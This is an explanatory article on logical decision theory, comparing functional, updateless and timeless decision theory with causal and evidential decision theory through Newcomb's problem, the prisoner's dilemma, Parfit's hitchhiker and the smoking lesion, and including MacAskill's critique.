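# Logical decision theory and the choice of a decision procedure as a binding policy

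## What are the hitchhiker and prisoner's dilemma puzzles?

Decision theory studies what an agent should do, given her beliefs and desires. In its two standard forms, causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT), the agent compares the physical acts open to her and performs the best one. Logical decision theory (LDT) is a family of newer theories in which she instead chooses the output of her own decision procedure, as if she were fixing that output everywhere that someone computes or predicts it. The difference matters mainly when other people act on forecasts of what she will do, and philosophers study such situations through a small set of puzzles. In Parfit's hitchhiker, a traveller in the desert can get a lift only from a driver who expects her to pay afterwards. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, two players meet once, and each does better by betraying the other,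 but if both betray, both end up worse off than if neither had. Much of the vocabulary for discussing these two puzzles comes from a third, Newcomb's problem.

### Expected utility, and two ways to compute it

The utility of an outcome is a number that measures how strongly the agent prefers it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* defines the expected utility of an act as the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its possible outcomes. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) gives the example of an act with nine chances in ten of bringing some benefit B and one chance in ten of losing something worth twice as much. Its expected benefit is 0.9B − 0.2B, or 0.7B. Writers on these puzzles usually let dollars stand for utility, so a second million dollars is worth as much to the agent as the first.

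The probabilities have to depend on the act. The encyclopedia illustrates this with a student who reasons that he will either pass his exam or fail it, that studying is wasted effort in both cases, and that he had better not study. He has overlooked that studying raises his chance of passing. So the formula needs the probability of each outcome *if* the agent performs the act A:

EU(A) = P(O₁ if A) × U(O₁) + P(O₂ if A) × U(O₂) + …

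CDT and EDT share this formula but interpret the word "if" differently. An evidential decision theorist reads it as ordinary conditional probability and asks how likely the outcome is, given the information that the agent performs A. A causal decision theorist reads it causally and asks how likely the outcome would be if the agent were to perform A while everything her act cannot affect stayed the same. Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, therefore start from conditionals of the form "If I were to do a, then c would happen".

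In *Functional Decision Theory*, which sets out one version of LDT, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) contrast EDT and CDT by the question an agent asks under each. Under EDT, she asks which act would be the best news to hear she had taken. Under CDT, she asks which act causes the best outcome. In their example, an agent can pick up either a $1 bill or a $100 bill. News that she took the $1 bill would suggest that she had a good reason, such as a stranger nearby paying $1,000 for $1 bills. But if she had taken the $1 bill in the situation as it actually was, she would simply be poorer.

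The two readings lead to the same choice in most everyday cases, because an act that makes a good outcome more likely is also a sign of it. They differ when an act is a sign of something it does not cause. The philosopher Robert Nozick described such a case in a letter that Gardner printed in *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (*Scientific American*, 1974). A man does not know which of two men was his father. One carried a dominant gene that causes both a scholarly temperament and a fatal disease in middle age; the other did not. The son would rather be an academic than a baseball player, but an academic career would be evidence that he has inherited the gene. Nozick thought it "perfectly wild" to choose baseball for that reason, since the son's choice cannot change who his father was.

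Causal decision theorists think such cases reveal a decisive fault in EDT. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus (2023)* mentions attempts by the evidentialists Jeffrey and Eells to amend the theory to bring its advice closer to that of causal decision theory. In discussions of these puzzles, "EDT" normally means the unamended version.

### Newcomb's problem

Nozick (1969), in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*, published a puzzle devised by the physicist William Newcomb. An agent faces a transparent box A, which holds $1,000, and an opaque box B, which holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only box B ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already forecast her choice. It put the million in box B if it predicted one-boxing and left the box empty if it predicted two-boxing. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, the predictor has been right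 99% of the time. The predictor has now left, and nothing can change what is in the boxes.

| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes box B only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

EDT recommends one-boxing. Given that the agent takes just the one box, the chance that it is full is 99%, so her expected utility is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Given that she takes both, the chance that this box is full is 1%, so her expected utility is 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

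CDT recommends two-boxing. The agent's choice has no influence on whether the million is there, so she should use the same probability p that it is there when evaluating both acts. One-boxing is then worth $1,000,000 × p and two-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × p + $1,000, which is $1,000 more whatever p is. Decision theorists call two-boxing the dominant act because it is better in every state of the world that the agent cannot affect.

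The conflict arises even if the predictor is only slightly more accurate than a coin toss. Many of Gardner's readers worked out that one-boxing has the higher conditional expectation once the predictor's accuracy exceeds 0.5005.

Each side finds its own answer obvious. One-boxers point out that nearly everyone who takes one box leaves with a million, while nearly everyone who takes two leaves with a thousand. Two-boxers know this and expect to find box B empty. Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* illustrates their reasoning with a friend who has seen inside box B and wants the agent to get as much money as possible. The friend will advise taking both boxes whether box B is full or empty, so the agent can follow that advice without hearing it. On the fact that one-boxers end up richer, Schwarz reports the reply that people who fly business class are also richer than average,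 but flying business class doesn't make them rich.

Of the first 148 letters *Scientific American* received from readers who tried to resolve the puzzle, 89 favoured one box and 37 favoured two. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, counts fifty-seven years of debate without a consensus among philosophers, and states conditions that rule out easy solutions. The agent has ample time to think after the predictor has filled the boxes, so her deliberation cannot influence the forecast. She plays once and cares only about the money from that round, so she has no reputation to build. Neal defends two-boxing for any predictor that people could actually build, but makes an exception for a nearly perfect one, which he thinks would have to simulate the agent's thoughts. If such a simulation would be conscious, the agent could not tell whether she was the original or the simulation,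 and he argues that even CDT would then have her take one box.

### The prisoner's dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma is named after a story about two arrested partners, each of whom can shorten their own prison term by testifying against the other. Yudkowsky and Soares use the sums of money from Newcomb's problem as the payoffs. Two players in separate rooms each choose, without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect.

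| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | $1,000,000 each | Agent $0, other $1,001,000 |
| Agent defects | Agent $1,001,000, other $0 | $1,000 each |

The players meet only once, so neither can reward or punish the other later. CDT recommends defection because the agent's choice has no effect on the other player's, and she gets $1,000 more by defecting whatever he does. Two CDT agents therefore get $1,000 each, although each would have received $1,000,000 if both had cooperated.

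EDT's recommendation depends on how much the agent can infer about the other player's choice from her own. If he is a stranger whose choice has nothing to do with hers, the probability that he cooperates is the same whichever act she chooses, so EDT recommends defection too. Suppose instead that she thinks he is 80% likely to choose as she does, a figure Schwarz uses for a similar game. Cooperation then has an expected utility of 0.8 × $1,000,000 = $800,000, and defection 0.2 × $1,001,000 + 0.8 × $1,000 = $201,000, so EDT recommends cooperation. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss the limiting case, in which the other player is a psychological twin who reasons exactly as the agent does. EDT recommends cooperating with the twin, while CDT still recommends defecting.

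With these payoffs, the prisoner's dilemma is a two-player version of Newcomb's problem. Defecting is like taking a thousand dollars and cooperating is like leaving it, and each player gets a million if and only if the other leaves his thousand. Lewis (1979) argued for this equivalence in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*. He held that the best way to predict whether someone will take the thousand is to put a replica of that person in a replica of the situation and watch. A sufficiently similar fellow prisoner serves as the replica, whether or not anyone uses him to make a forecast. Lewis was a two-boxer. Neal disagrees with the comparison. He holds that the prisoner's dilemma is closer to what he calls an impersonal Newcomb problem, and that defecting is the right choice in the dilemma.

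### Parfit's hitchhiker

In Parfit's story, he is driving through a desert at midnight when his car breaks down, and the only other driver there is a stranger. He offers her a great reward for taking him home, but he can pay only once they arrive. He cannot lie convincingly, because a blush or his tone of voice always gives him away. He is also what Parfit calls "never self-denying", meaning that he never does what he believes will be worse for him. Once he is home, paying would be worse for him than keeping the money. He knows he would break his promise, and the stranger can tell, so he spends the night in the desert.

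Parfit argues that the traveller cannot simply decide to keep the promise, even though that decision would get him home, because nobody can decide to do what he knows he will not do. As long as the traveller knows that he is never self-denying, he cannot sincerely intend to pay. Parfit was discussing the Self-interest Theory, which says that each person's supremely rational aim is that his own life go as well as possible. He did not think the story made this theory fail in its own terms.

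A later version by Yudkowsky and Soares raises the stakes and adds numbers. The agent is dying in the desert, and a driver offers to take her to the city if she will withdraw $1,000 from a cash machine there and hand it over. The driver cannot enforce payment but detects lies with 99% accuracy. If the driver leaves her behind, the agent loses the equivalent of $1,000,000. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment (2020)* points out that the driver plays the same role as the predictor in Newcomb's problem, because she acts on a forecast of what the agent will do.

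Suppose the agent has reached the city. Under CDT, she treats the driver's forecast as fixed, concludes that paying would only lose her $1,000, and refuses. She also refuses under EDT, although EDT recommends giving up $1,000 in Newcomb's problem. In that problem she cannot see into box B, so leaving the $1,000 behind is favorable evidence about its contents. In the hitchhiker puzzle she already knows she is in the city, so paying is evidence only that she will be $1,000 poorer. An agent who can foresee this reasoning cannot honestly promise to pay, and the driver will almost always leave her stranded.

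If the driver misjudges both sincere and insincere promises 1% of the time, an agent who would pay loses an average of 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990. An agent who would refuse loses an average of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, since she deceives the driver and rides for free in the remaining 1% of cases.

### Acts, policies and decision procedures

An act is a single physical event, such as handing over $1,000 at a cash machine on a particular evening. A policy is a rule that assigns an act to every observation the agent might make, including those she never makes. For example, the hitchhiker's policy might include "pay if I reach the city". A decision procedure is the function that turns her beliefs, goals and observations into an act. The same procedure gives her a policy for the hitchhiker problem, Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma.

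In the hitchhiker case, refusing to pay is the better act by $1,000 once the ride is over, but paying on arrival is the better policy by $979,010 before the driver has made up her mind. The rankings of acts and policies can differ because, between the forecast and the payment, the agent learns that she has arrived. In the prisoner's dilemma, she learns nothing before she moves, so choosing a policy amounts to choosing an act. The decision procedure is what matters when she plays against a twin, because both players run the same one and therefore reach the same conclusion.

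A causal decision theorist can accept these distinctions and still refuse to pay. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar position on Newcomb's problem, that a rational person would cultivate a disposition to one-box beforehand, although one-boxing itself remains irrational.

The agent faces much the same difficulty in all of these puzzles. One act costs her $1,000, and $1,000,000 depends on whether someone else expects her to do it or reasons as she does. She would gain if a driver or a predictor knew that she would give up the $1,000. She would also gain in the prisoner's dilemma if the other player knew this, provided that he cooperates only with people he expects to cooperate; against a player who defects regardless, she would only lose the money. But by the time she has to give up the $1,000, the driver has already driven her and the predictor has already filled the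 box, so giving it up looks like a pure loss. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that agents following either standard theory would do better in the desert if they could bind themselves to pay. But the traveller can only promise to pay, and the driver can see that she does not mean it.

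## What is logical decision theory, and how does it reach a choice?

Logical decision theorists think that when the traveller asks what would happen if she refused to pay, she should imagine her decision procedure producing a refusal. A driver who can tell how she decides would then have expected the refusal and left her in the desert. They think her mistake is to imagine keeping the $1,000 while everything that has already happened, including the driver's forecast, stays the same. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, an unfinished online guide that argues for the approach, gives the principle as "Choose as if controlling the logical output of your decision algorithm." The algorithm is the agent's decision procedure, and its logical output is the answer it yields for a given input. That answer is the same whether or not anyone works it out, just as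 6,288 + 1,048 is 7,336 whether or not anyone has done the sum.

### The members of the family

Most of the people who developed these theories came from computer science, where it is natural to think of an agent as a program that others might copy or read. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, set out updateless decision theory (UDT) in a 2009 post on the forum LessWrong. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) extended the diagrams that causal decision theorists use so that they could show several processes carrying out the same computation, including the agent's own decision. He called the result timeless decision theory (TDT). Yudkowsky and Soares set out functional decision theory (FDT) in a 2017 paper, with support from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the safety of advanced AI.

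*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) explains that UDT combines two ideas that an agent could adopt separately. The first is to choose a policy instead of an act. The agent works out which policy has the highest expected utility before she considers any observations, then looks up what that policy prescribes for what she has observed. The theory is "updateless" because she does not revise her probabilities before choosing. The philosopher David Gauthier had already argued in 1994 for choosing whole policies. The second idea is to vary the decision procedure's output, and everything that depends on it, instead of one physical act. Soares and Fallenstein credit this idea to Yudkowsky and, independently, to the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn.

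A causal decision theorist who started choosing policies instead of individual acts, but changed nothing else, would still defect against her psychological twin, because she would still treat the twin's move as fixed. The twins cooperate when each treats her choice as determining the output of the decision procedure they share.

TDT includes the idea about outputs but not the one about policies. On the usual reading, a TDT agent first updates on what she has seen and then chooses an act. She therefore does worse than a UDT agent in problems such as counterfactual mugging, where paying would help her only in a situation she already knows is not the actual one. FDT is harder to classify because the equations in the 2017 paper are for choosing acts, but Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that they prefer a version that chooses policies. They add that, as far as they can tell, the difference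 matters only in some problems with several agents.

| Theory | What the agent chooses | What she does with her observations |
|---|---|---|
| TDT | An act, as the output of her procedure | Updates on them first (usual reading) |
| UDT | A policy | Chooses before updating, then looks up the act |
| FDT, 2017 equations | An act, as the output of her procedure | Uses them to settle which output to vary, without updating |
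| FDT, version its authors prefer | A policy | Chooses before updating, then looks up the act |

### Subjunctive dependence

Suppose that a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo are both computing 6,288 + 1,048. Anyone who sees 7,336 on the Paris display can be almost sure that the Tokyo display shows it too, although neither machine affects the other. The displays match because both depend on the sum. The two designs probably have common ancestors, but Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the displays would agree just as reliably if aliens who had discovered arithmetic for themselves had built the second calculator on the far side of the universe. They say that when two physical systems compute the same function, the systems' behaviour "subjunctively depends" on that function.

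Logical decision theory treats causal dependence as a special case of subjunctive dependence. Suppose two calculators, one in Paris and one in Tokyo, compute the same sum. If a scribe in Paris writes down whatever her calculator shows, her note depends causally on the calculator and subjunctively on the sum. Correlation alone does not create subjunctive dependence. If both calculators happen to be pink, the one in Tokyo would still be pink if the scribe had bought a green one, so the colours do not depend on each other or on any function that the machines share.

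A reliable predictor and the person she predicts are like the two calculators. The predictor needs an accurate representation of how the agent decides, and she must base her forecast on what this representation does, but she need not be a copy of the agent, as a twin is. Errors weaken the connection but don't remove it. A cosmic ray might corrupt one calculator's circuits, but each calculator's display is still a good guide to the other's. Similarly, a predictor's forecast can still be a good guide to the agent's choice even if she misjudges the agent one time in a hundred.

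A CDT agent holds fixed everything that her act would not cause. An FDT agent instead holds fixed everything that does not subjunctively depend on the output of her decision procedure. She thinks that her procedure must give the same answer whenever it is given the same question, just as a sum must. So she never considers a case in which she takes two boxes after a perfect predictor, running the same procedure on the same input, found that she would take one.

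### The three formulas

Yudkowsky and Soares write EDT, CDT and FDT as three rules for maximising expected utility. In slightly simplified notation:

EDT: choose the a that maximises E(V | OBS = x, ACT = a)

CDT: choose the a that maximises E(V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x)

FDT: choose the a that maximises E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

V is the utility of the outcome, and E is its average, weighted by the agent's probabilities, P. The vertical bar means "given". ACT stands for what the agent physically does, and a for one of the acts open to her. OBS stands for what she observes, and x for what she has observed. In Newcomb's problem she observes no evidence about the contents of box B, so we can omit x.

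The EDT formula uses ordinary conditional probability, so it needs nothing but P.

CDT also needs a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. The expression do(ACT = a), which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, is an instruction for altering that graph. The agent sets ACT to a and cuts the arrows leading into it, so that her choice no longer carries information about its causes. She then recalculates the probabilities of everything ACT affects, directly or indirectly, and leaves all other probabilities unchanged.

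An FDT agent performs the same operation at a different point. Her graph, G, shows logical as well as causal dependence. It contains a variable for the output of her decision procedure, with arrows to everything that depends on it, such as her own act, a predictor's forecast or a twin's act. This variable is called FDT(P, G, x), and it stands for the procedure's output given the probabilities P, the graph G and the observation x. Her model therefore includes a symbol for the conclusion she is about to reach. This need not be circular, because she can reason about the symbol without knowing its value, as a mathematician can reason about the millionth digit of π. A theorem of the logician Stephen Kleene shows how to write programs that contain accurate descriptions of themselves.

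CDT and FDT also differ in how they use observations. When a CDT agent learns something, she revises her probabilities and then compares acts. An FDT agent keeps her probabilities the same and uses the observation to select which variable to alter, because her procedure has a separate output for each observation. For the hitchhiker at the cash machine, that variable is the output for "I have reached the city", which the driver was trying to predict.

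Arbital gives a formula for the version of FDT that chooses policies:

choose the π that maximises Σ U(o) × P(Q = π ▷ o), then perform π(s)

Here Q is the agent's procedure, π is a policy, s is what she perceives, and the sum runs over the possible outcomes o, each with its utility U(o). The triangle marks a logical counterfactual, so P(Q = π ▷ o) is the probability of outcome o supposing that Q outputs π. Neither FDT formula shows how to work out such suppositions.

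FDT gives the same advice as EDT and CDT whenever everything correlated with the agent's act is something the act causes.

### Newcomb's problem under each formula

In Newcomb's problem the formulas differ only in the probability they assign to box B being full.

| | Chance that B is full: one box / two boxes | Value of one-boxing | Value of two-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | 0.99 / 0.01 | $990,000 | $11,000 |
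| CDT | p / p | $1,000,000 × p | $1,000,000 × p + $1,000 |
| FDT | 0.99 / 0.01 | $990,000 | $11,000 |

An FDT agent begins by setting the output of her procedure to "one box". One arrow from that variable leads to her own body, which takes one box. Another leads to the predictor, who is right about the procedure 99% of the time and therefore fills box B with probability 0.99. She then sets the output to "two boxes". Now her body takes both, and the chance that the predictor filled box B falls to 0.01. These are the probabilities that EDT uses, so the expected utilities are the same too, and she takes one box. (The 2017 paper prints $999,000 for EDT's value of one-boxing, which is a slip.)

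A CDT agent's graph has no arrow from her act to the box, so the same p appears for both of her acts.

The theories disagree about a single number, d, which is the difference between the agent's chance of getting the million if she gives up the $1,000 and her chance if she does not. Giving up the $1,000 is worthwhile if d × $1,000,000 is more than $1,000, that is, if d is more than 0.001. In Newcomb's problem, d is 0 under CDT and 0.98 under EDT and FDT.

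EDT and FDT arrive at this figure by different routes. The EDT agent treats one-boxing as evidence that the million is in box B. The FDT agent asks what else would be different if her procedure had a different output. The same question keeps her from switching to two boxes at the last moment, even though she is 99% sure that the million is there, because she knows that FDT agents take one box, and could apparently take the other $1,000 as well. To evaluate the switch, she has to suppose that her procedure outputs "two boxes" on this very input, and in that case the predictor would probably have left box B empty. Yudkowsky and Soares stress that this reasoning does not require a signal to travel back in time. An FDT agent can accept ordinary physics and agree that her hand has no effect on the contents of the box.

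Causal decision theorists will reply that two-boxing still dominates. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that dominance depends on what the agent holds fixed when she varies her choice. Two-boxing dominates if she holds the forecast fixed, but switching to two boxes makes her worse off if she instead holds fixed how the forecast depends on her procedure. An appeal to dominance therefore assumes CDT's way of imagining alternatives and can't independently support it. The same is true when an FDT agent appeals to her own version of dominance.

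### The smoking lesion

EDT and FDT give identical figures in Newcomb's problem. The traditional case for separating them is the smoking lesion, published by the philosopher Brian Skyrms in 1980. In an imaginary world, smoking does not cause cancer. Some people have an arterial lesion that makes them love smoking and also gives 99% of them a fatal lung cancer. Only 1% of people without the lesion get the cancer. An agent who cannot tell whether she has the lesion values smoking at $1,000 and not dying of cancer at $1,000,000.

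If smoking is a sure sign of the lesion, the EDT calculation is the same as in Newcomb's problem. Refraining is worth $990,000 and smoking $11,000, so an EDT agent refrains, although this does nothing for her health. A CDT agent smokes because she knows she cannot affect the lesion. Gibbard and Harper concluded that the two problems have the same structure, and that a rational agent must either take two boxes and smoke or take one box and refrain.

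An FDT agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem and smokes in the smoking lesion problem. Her graph has an arrow from her procedure's output to the predictor's forecast, because the predictor reasoned about that procedure. It has no arrow from the output to the lesion, because the lesion involves no such reasoning. So for her, d is 0.98 in Newcomb's problem and 0 in the smoking lesion. Under EDT, d is 0.98 in both problems, and under CDT it is 0 in both.

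Even a CDT agent should find one argument for this distinction hard to dismiss. Yudkowsky asks what she would do if she could bind herself in advance, using a similar example with chewing gum and a gene in place of cigarettes and a lesion. Before the predictor has examined her, she would gladly resolve, irrevocably, to take one box, because the resolution would cause the predictor to fill that box. She would see no point in resolving never to smoke, however early, because this would not make the lesion any less likely. The two problems therefore differ by her own causal standards. The argument does not show that she should take one box once the predictor has left, so a two-boxer can accept all of it.

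Yudkowsky and Soares also work the case out in full. The lesion acts through the agent's desires, so an agent who knew what she wanted would already know whether she had it. They therefore have to assume that she cannot tell what she prefers. She might be running a procedure that values smoking or one that slightly dislikes it, and the output she is varying controls her body only if she has the lesion. If p is the probability of the lesion, smoking is worth p × $1,000 more than refraining. With p at one half, and assuming that she would refrain if she disliked smoking, the totals are $500,500 for smoking and $500,000 for refraining.

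The case is unfair to EDT as well. If everyone followed EDT, nobody would smoke, and smoking would not be correlated with the lesion. An EDT agent can believe in the correlation only if most of her population decides in some other way and she does not realise this. Yudkowsky and Soares call the problem "badly confused" and advise philosophers to abandon it. Neal distinguishes a version in which the lesion affects what people want from one in which it affects their decision rule. The calculation above applies to the first version. In the second, an agent's use of a particular decision theory would itself be evidence about her health.

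A case about termites shows the same contrast without requiring the agent to be ignorant of her own desires. She has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A perfect predictor with a reputation for honesty finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts how she would respond to a letter asking for $1,000. The predictor sends the letter only if either the house is free of termites and she will pay, or it has termites and she will not. The letter explains all this. An EDT agent who receives it reasons that paying would be good news, since it would mean that there are no termites, so she pays.

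FDT recommends refusing. Let t be the probability of termites. An agent who pays when she gets such a letter loses an average of $1,000,000 × t to termites and $1,000 × (1 − t) to the sender, because the letter reaches her whenever the house is sound. An agent who refuses loses only the termite damage. Her response affects when she gets letters, but not whether she has termites. A CDT agent also refuses, so the case counts against EDT but does not help decide between CDT and FDT.

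### Supposing that a computation came out differently

In all of these examples, somebody had already drawn the graph. Pearl worked out how to infer the direction of causation from observation and experiment, which gives a method for drawing causal graphs. One can flip a switch to find out whether it controls a lamp, but nobody can change the result of a fixed computation. The sum of 6,288 and 1,048 is always 7,336, so no experiment can show what else would change if it were 3,159. Yudkowsky and Soares describe working out subjunctive dependence from evidence as perhaps the largest open problem for FDT, and they are not sure that Pearl's kind of graph can represent such dependence.

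Two exact copies of a program are easy to represent, because one variable can stand for the output of both. Most real cases are harder. For example, a driver may know the traveller's character well but her reasoning only roughly, and then it is unclear which arrows the graph should contain. According to Arbital, it is doubtful whether TDT's diagrams can represent anything more complicated than the same algorithm running in two places.

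The supposition itself raises a further puzzle. A procedure has only one output for a given input. If that output is "one box", then the statement that it is "two boxes" is logically false, just as it is false that 91 is a prime number. Philosophers call a conditional that starts from an impossibility a counterpossible, and the usual tools for evaluating conditionals fail on it. In standard logic, everything follows from a contradiction, so an agent who could prove that she will take one box could also prove that if she takes two she gets a million dollars, and that if she takes two she gets nothing. Ordinary probability theory doesn't help either, because it gives a logical falsehood probability zero and leaves probabilities conditional on it undefined.

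Yudkowsky and Soares consider and reject a variant in which the agent asks what would happen if she used a different procedure. This is meant to avoid impossible suppositions, since using a different procedure seems possible. But the predictor forecast the output of her actual procedure. For the forecast to match her choice, she would have to imagine all predictors behaving as if her actual procedure had given the other procedure's answer, which is the supposition she was trying to avoid.

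Soares and Fallenstein wrote in 2014 that no fully satisfactory formal account of logical counterfactuals existed. Arbital describes two partial accounts. TDT relies on a causal diagram with logical facts added by hand. In proof-based decision theory, the agent takes "my procedure outputs a" as a premise and searches for what follows from it. Programmers can run such agents as working code, but in some edge cases the derivations don't match what anyone would mean by supposing that the procedure outputs a.

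Defenders of LDT argue that CDT is not obviously better off. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a deterministic agent in a deterministic world. She will perform exactly one act, so if she uses CDT and considers the alternatives, she is also imagining something that cannot happen. Arbital adds that if we have to imagine a world in which 91 is prime, it should at least be prime every time. Imagining that one's own procedure defects while an identical procedure in the next room cooperates is like imagining that 91 is prime on some occasions and composite on others.

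Arbital also gives an example in which CDT misjudges the value of the act the agent actually performs. Suppose that two-thirds of people take one box, and that a CDT agent who has not yet reached her decision uses this as her probability that box B is full. She values two-boxing at about $667,667. She takes both boxes and, if the predictor is as accurate as reputed, finds $1,000. Some causal decision theorists would have her notice her own inclination and revise the estimate before acting. That corrects the estimate here, but it can leave her switching back and forth in problems where each inclination gives her a reason to do the opposite.

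These replies establish that every decision theory requires the agent to imagine things that will not happen. CDT still has an advantage over FDT, because a causal decision theorist can use Pearl's rules to construct what she imagines. Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of a satisfactory account of counterpossible reasoning FDT's main drawback relative to CDT, but they consider the difficulty technical rather than philosophical. They point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because mathematicians do not know which of the two is impossible, whereas an FDT agent who has finished deliberating knows which alternatives are impossible and must still be able to say what would have happened if she had chosen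 them.

### When do two systems run the same procedure?

The philosopher William MacAskill thinks the difficulty is more than technical. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), he calls FDT "a promissory note" because, without an account of its counterfactuals, nobody can say what it recommends, even in the examples meant to support it. He argues that the most natural account gives the wrong results because the laws of nature depend on mathematics. A world in which 6,288 + 1,048 is not 7,336 would have radically different laws and perhaps no atoms, so an agent who imagined it would not be thinking about boxes of money.

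MacAskill also argues that there is no fact about whether two systems run the same algorithm. Suppose a foreign calculator is like an ordinary one, except that it displays a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one would not. If the minus sign has its usual meaning in that country, the calculator computes the sum and outputs its negative, so it runs a different algorithm. If its meaning there is reversed, the calculator runs the same algorithm in a different notation. In MacAskill's view, there are only two physical objects and a choice of how to interpret them. The same would hold for an agent and a predictor who simulates her, so FDT would recommend taking one box on one interpretation of the simulation and two boxes on another.

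The calculators are not the best support for this conclusion, because subjunctive dependence does not require matching displays. If the sum were different, both displays would change, however people read the minus sign. Similarly, a predictor might record one-boxing as "0" or "1" in her notes. The agent has the same reason to take one box either way, as long as the predictor fills the box when she expects one-boxing.

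However, MacAskill expects the problem to recur for any account of when one system's output depends on another's algorithm, and he has a stronger argument for this. On most theories of physical computation, a system runs an algorithm if there is a suitable mapping from its physical states to the states of the algorithm. Such mappings are plentiful, so some part of the American economy might happen to match the agent's decision procedure under one of them. She would then have to imagine the economy changing along with her choice. To exclude this, a functional decision theorist needs a principled limit on which mappings count. The 2017 paper does not offer one and explicitly takes no position on what computations ultimately are.

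Many predictors do not seem to run the agent's procedure. In one of MacAskill's examples, Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two, and the predictor looks only at nationality. FDT appears to class this as mere correlation and to recommend two boxes. MacAskill thinks that most ways of predicting people are like this, so that FDT would seldom recommend one-boxing, even though it was designed to do so. Abram Demski, a researcher who works on these theories, suggested to him that FDT's defenders could accept two-boxing in such cases. Yudkowsky's test also supports two-boxing here, because a resolution to take one box would not turn an English agent into a Scot, and so even a CDT agent with plenty of warning would see no reason to make it. A predictor who relies on the agent's past choices is harder to classify, since those choices may have come from the procedure she is using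 now.

MacAskill also objects that FDT makes the right choice change abruptly at an arbitrary point. In a series of cases that runs from a brainless process like the lesion to a full-blown predictor, each only slightly different from the one before, FDT's recommendation must switch somewhere from two boxes to one. Part of the answer is that dependence comes in degrees. As the process becomes a better model of the agent's reasoning, d can rise gradually from 0, and the recommendation switches when d passes 0.001. At that point the two acts are almost equally good, and any theory that maximises expected utility has such switching points. But this reply assumes that there is a fact about how large d is in each case, which MacAskill doubts.

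A reply posted below the critique, evidently by Demski, concedes some of this. He took FDT to be an umbrella term for a group of theories, vague partly by design, and recommends UDT as a more definite example. UDT has a clear meaning when a single agent faces a problem described as a tree of choices and chance events, with a probability for each chance event. She adopts the policy with the highest expected utility at the start of the tree. Whoever drew the tree has already specified how the forecast depends on the policy, so nobody has to decide whether two physical systems run the same algorithm. Demski adds that the sources of the indeterminacy cause problems for other theories too. For instance, an EDT agent who is a computer program gets into difficulty if she can prove too much about what she will do. He grants that his answer doesn't cover games with several players or uncertainty about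 logical facts.

So the hitchhiker can get a definite answer from UDT if the story specifies how the driver's forecast depends on her policy. UDT is less helpful to a prisoner's dilemma player who faces someone roughly like herself and has to judge how closely their reasoning matches. People were still arguing over these foundations in 2026. In June and July, LessWrong contributors posted essays such as "Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong" and "Pragmatic FDT, and predictors as game theory". In August, Neal presented FDT's reasoning about the lesion as his own understanding of the theory.

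The driver in the desert reads faces and need not know how the traveller makes decisions, so she resembles MacAskill's predictors who do not run the agent's procedure. Arbital suggests that her prediction still depends on that procedure, through the traveller's own forecast. When asked whether she will pay, the traveller has to predict what she will do at the cash machine, which she does by thinking through the choice she will face there. If she foresees a refusal, it shows in her face, so the driver can forecast the decision without modelling it herself.

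## Why pay the driver once you are safe?

Suppose the driver believed the traveller and has brought her to a cash machine in the city. Nobody can make her pay, and the two will never meet again, so walking away would save her $1,000. Logical decision theorists think she should still pay, and for selfish reasons. Their case does not rely on gratitude or the morality of promises.

### Reasoning at the cash machine

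Under both standard theories, she should refuse. Under CDT, this is because the driver's forecast is already fixed, and under EDT, because paying is no longer evidence of a rescue. According to Arbital, an EDT traveller who saw herself refuse would conclude that the driver had misread her face, not that she was still in the desert.

Her refusal depends on the driver being fallible. If the driver could never be wrong, the traveller would have to give refusing in the city probability zero, and Yudkowsky and Soares define EDT so that it ignores acts with probability zero. Paying would then be her only option. If the driver has even the slightest chance of error, she can also consider refusing, which is better than paying under EDT.

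A traveller who follows LDT supposes that her procedure outputs "refuse" when its input is "I have reached the city", and works out what else would be different. In Arbital's TDT diagram of the case, this output is Q(city), and a separate output, Q(desert), determines what she does if the driver leaves her behind. An arrow runs from Q(city) to the driver's forecast, and another runs from the forecast to the driver's decision whether to take her, which determines whether she reaches the city. When she sets Q(city) to "refuse" and follows the arrows, she finds that she would have died in the desert.

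She can be certain that she is in the city and still accept this conclusion, just as someone who has caught a train can accept that she would have missed it if she had overslept. Unlike oversleeping, which would have happened before the train left, the refusal would happen after the lift. The LDT traveller thinks this difference does not matter, because the driver was forecasting the output of a procedure that the traveller already had in the desert.

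### How good a judge must the driver be?

Let p be the probability that the driver judges a traveller correctly, and suppose p is the same for payers and refusers. A traveller whose policy is to pay gets the lift and pays $1,000 with probability p; otherwise she is left behind and loses $1,000,000. A traveller whose policy is to refuse is left behind and loses $1,000,000 with probability p; otherwise she rides for free.

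Value of paying = −$1,000 × p − $1,000,000 × (1 − p)

Value of refusing = −$1,000,000 × p

Paying is the better policy when 1,999,000 × p is greater than 1,000,000, which means when p is above about 0.50025.

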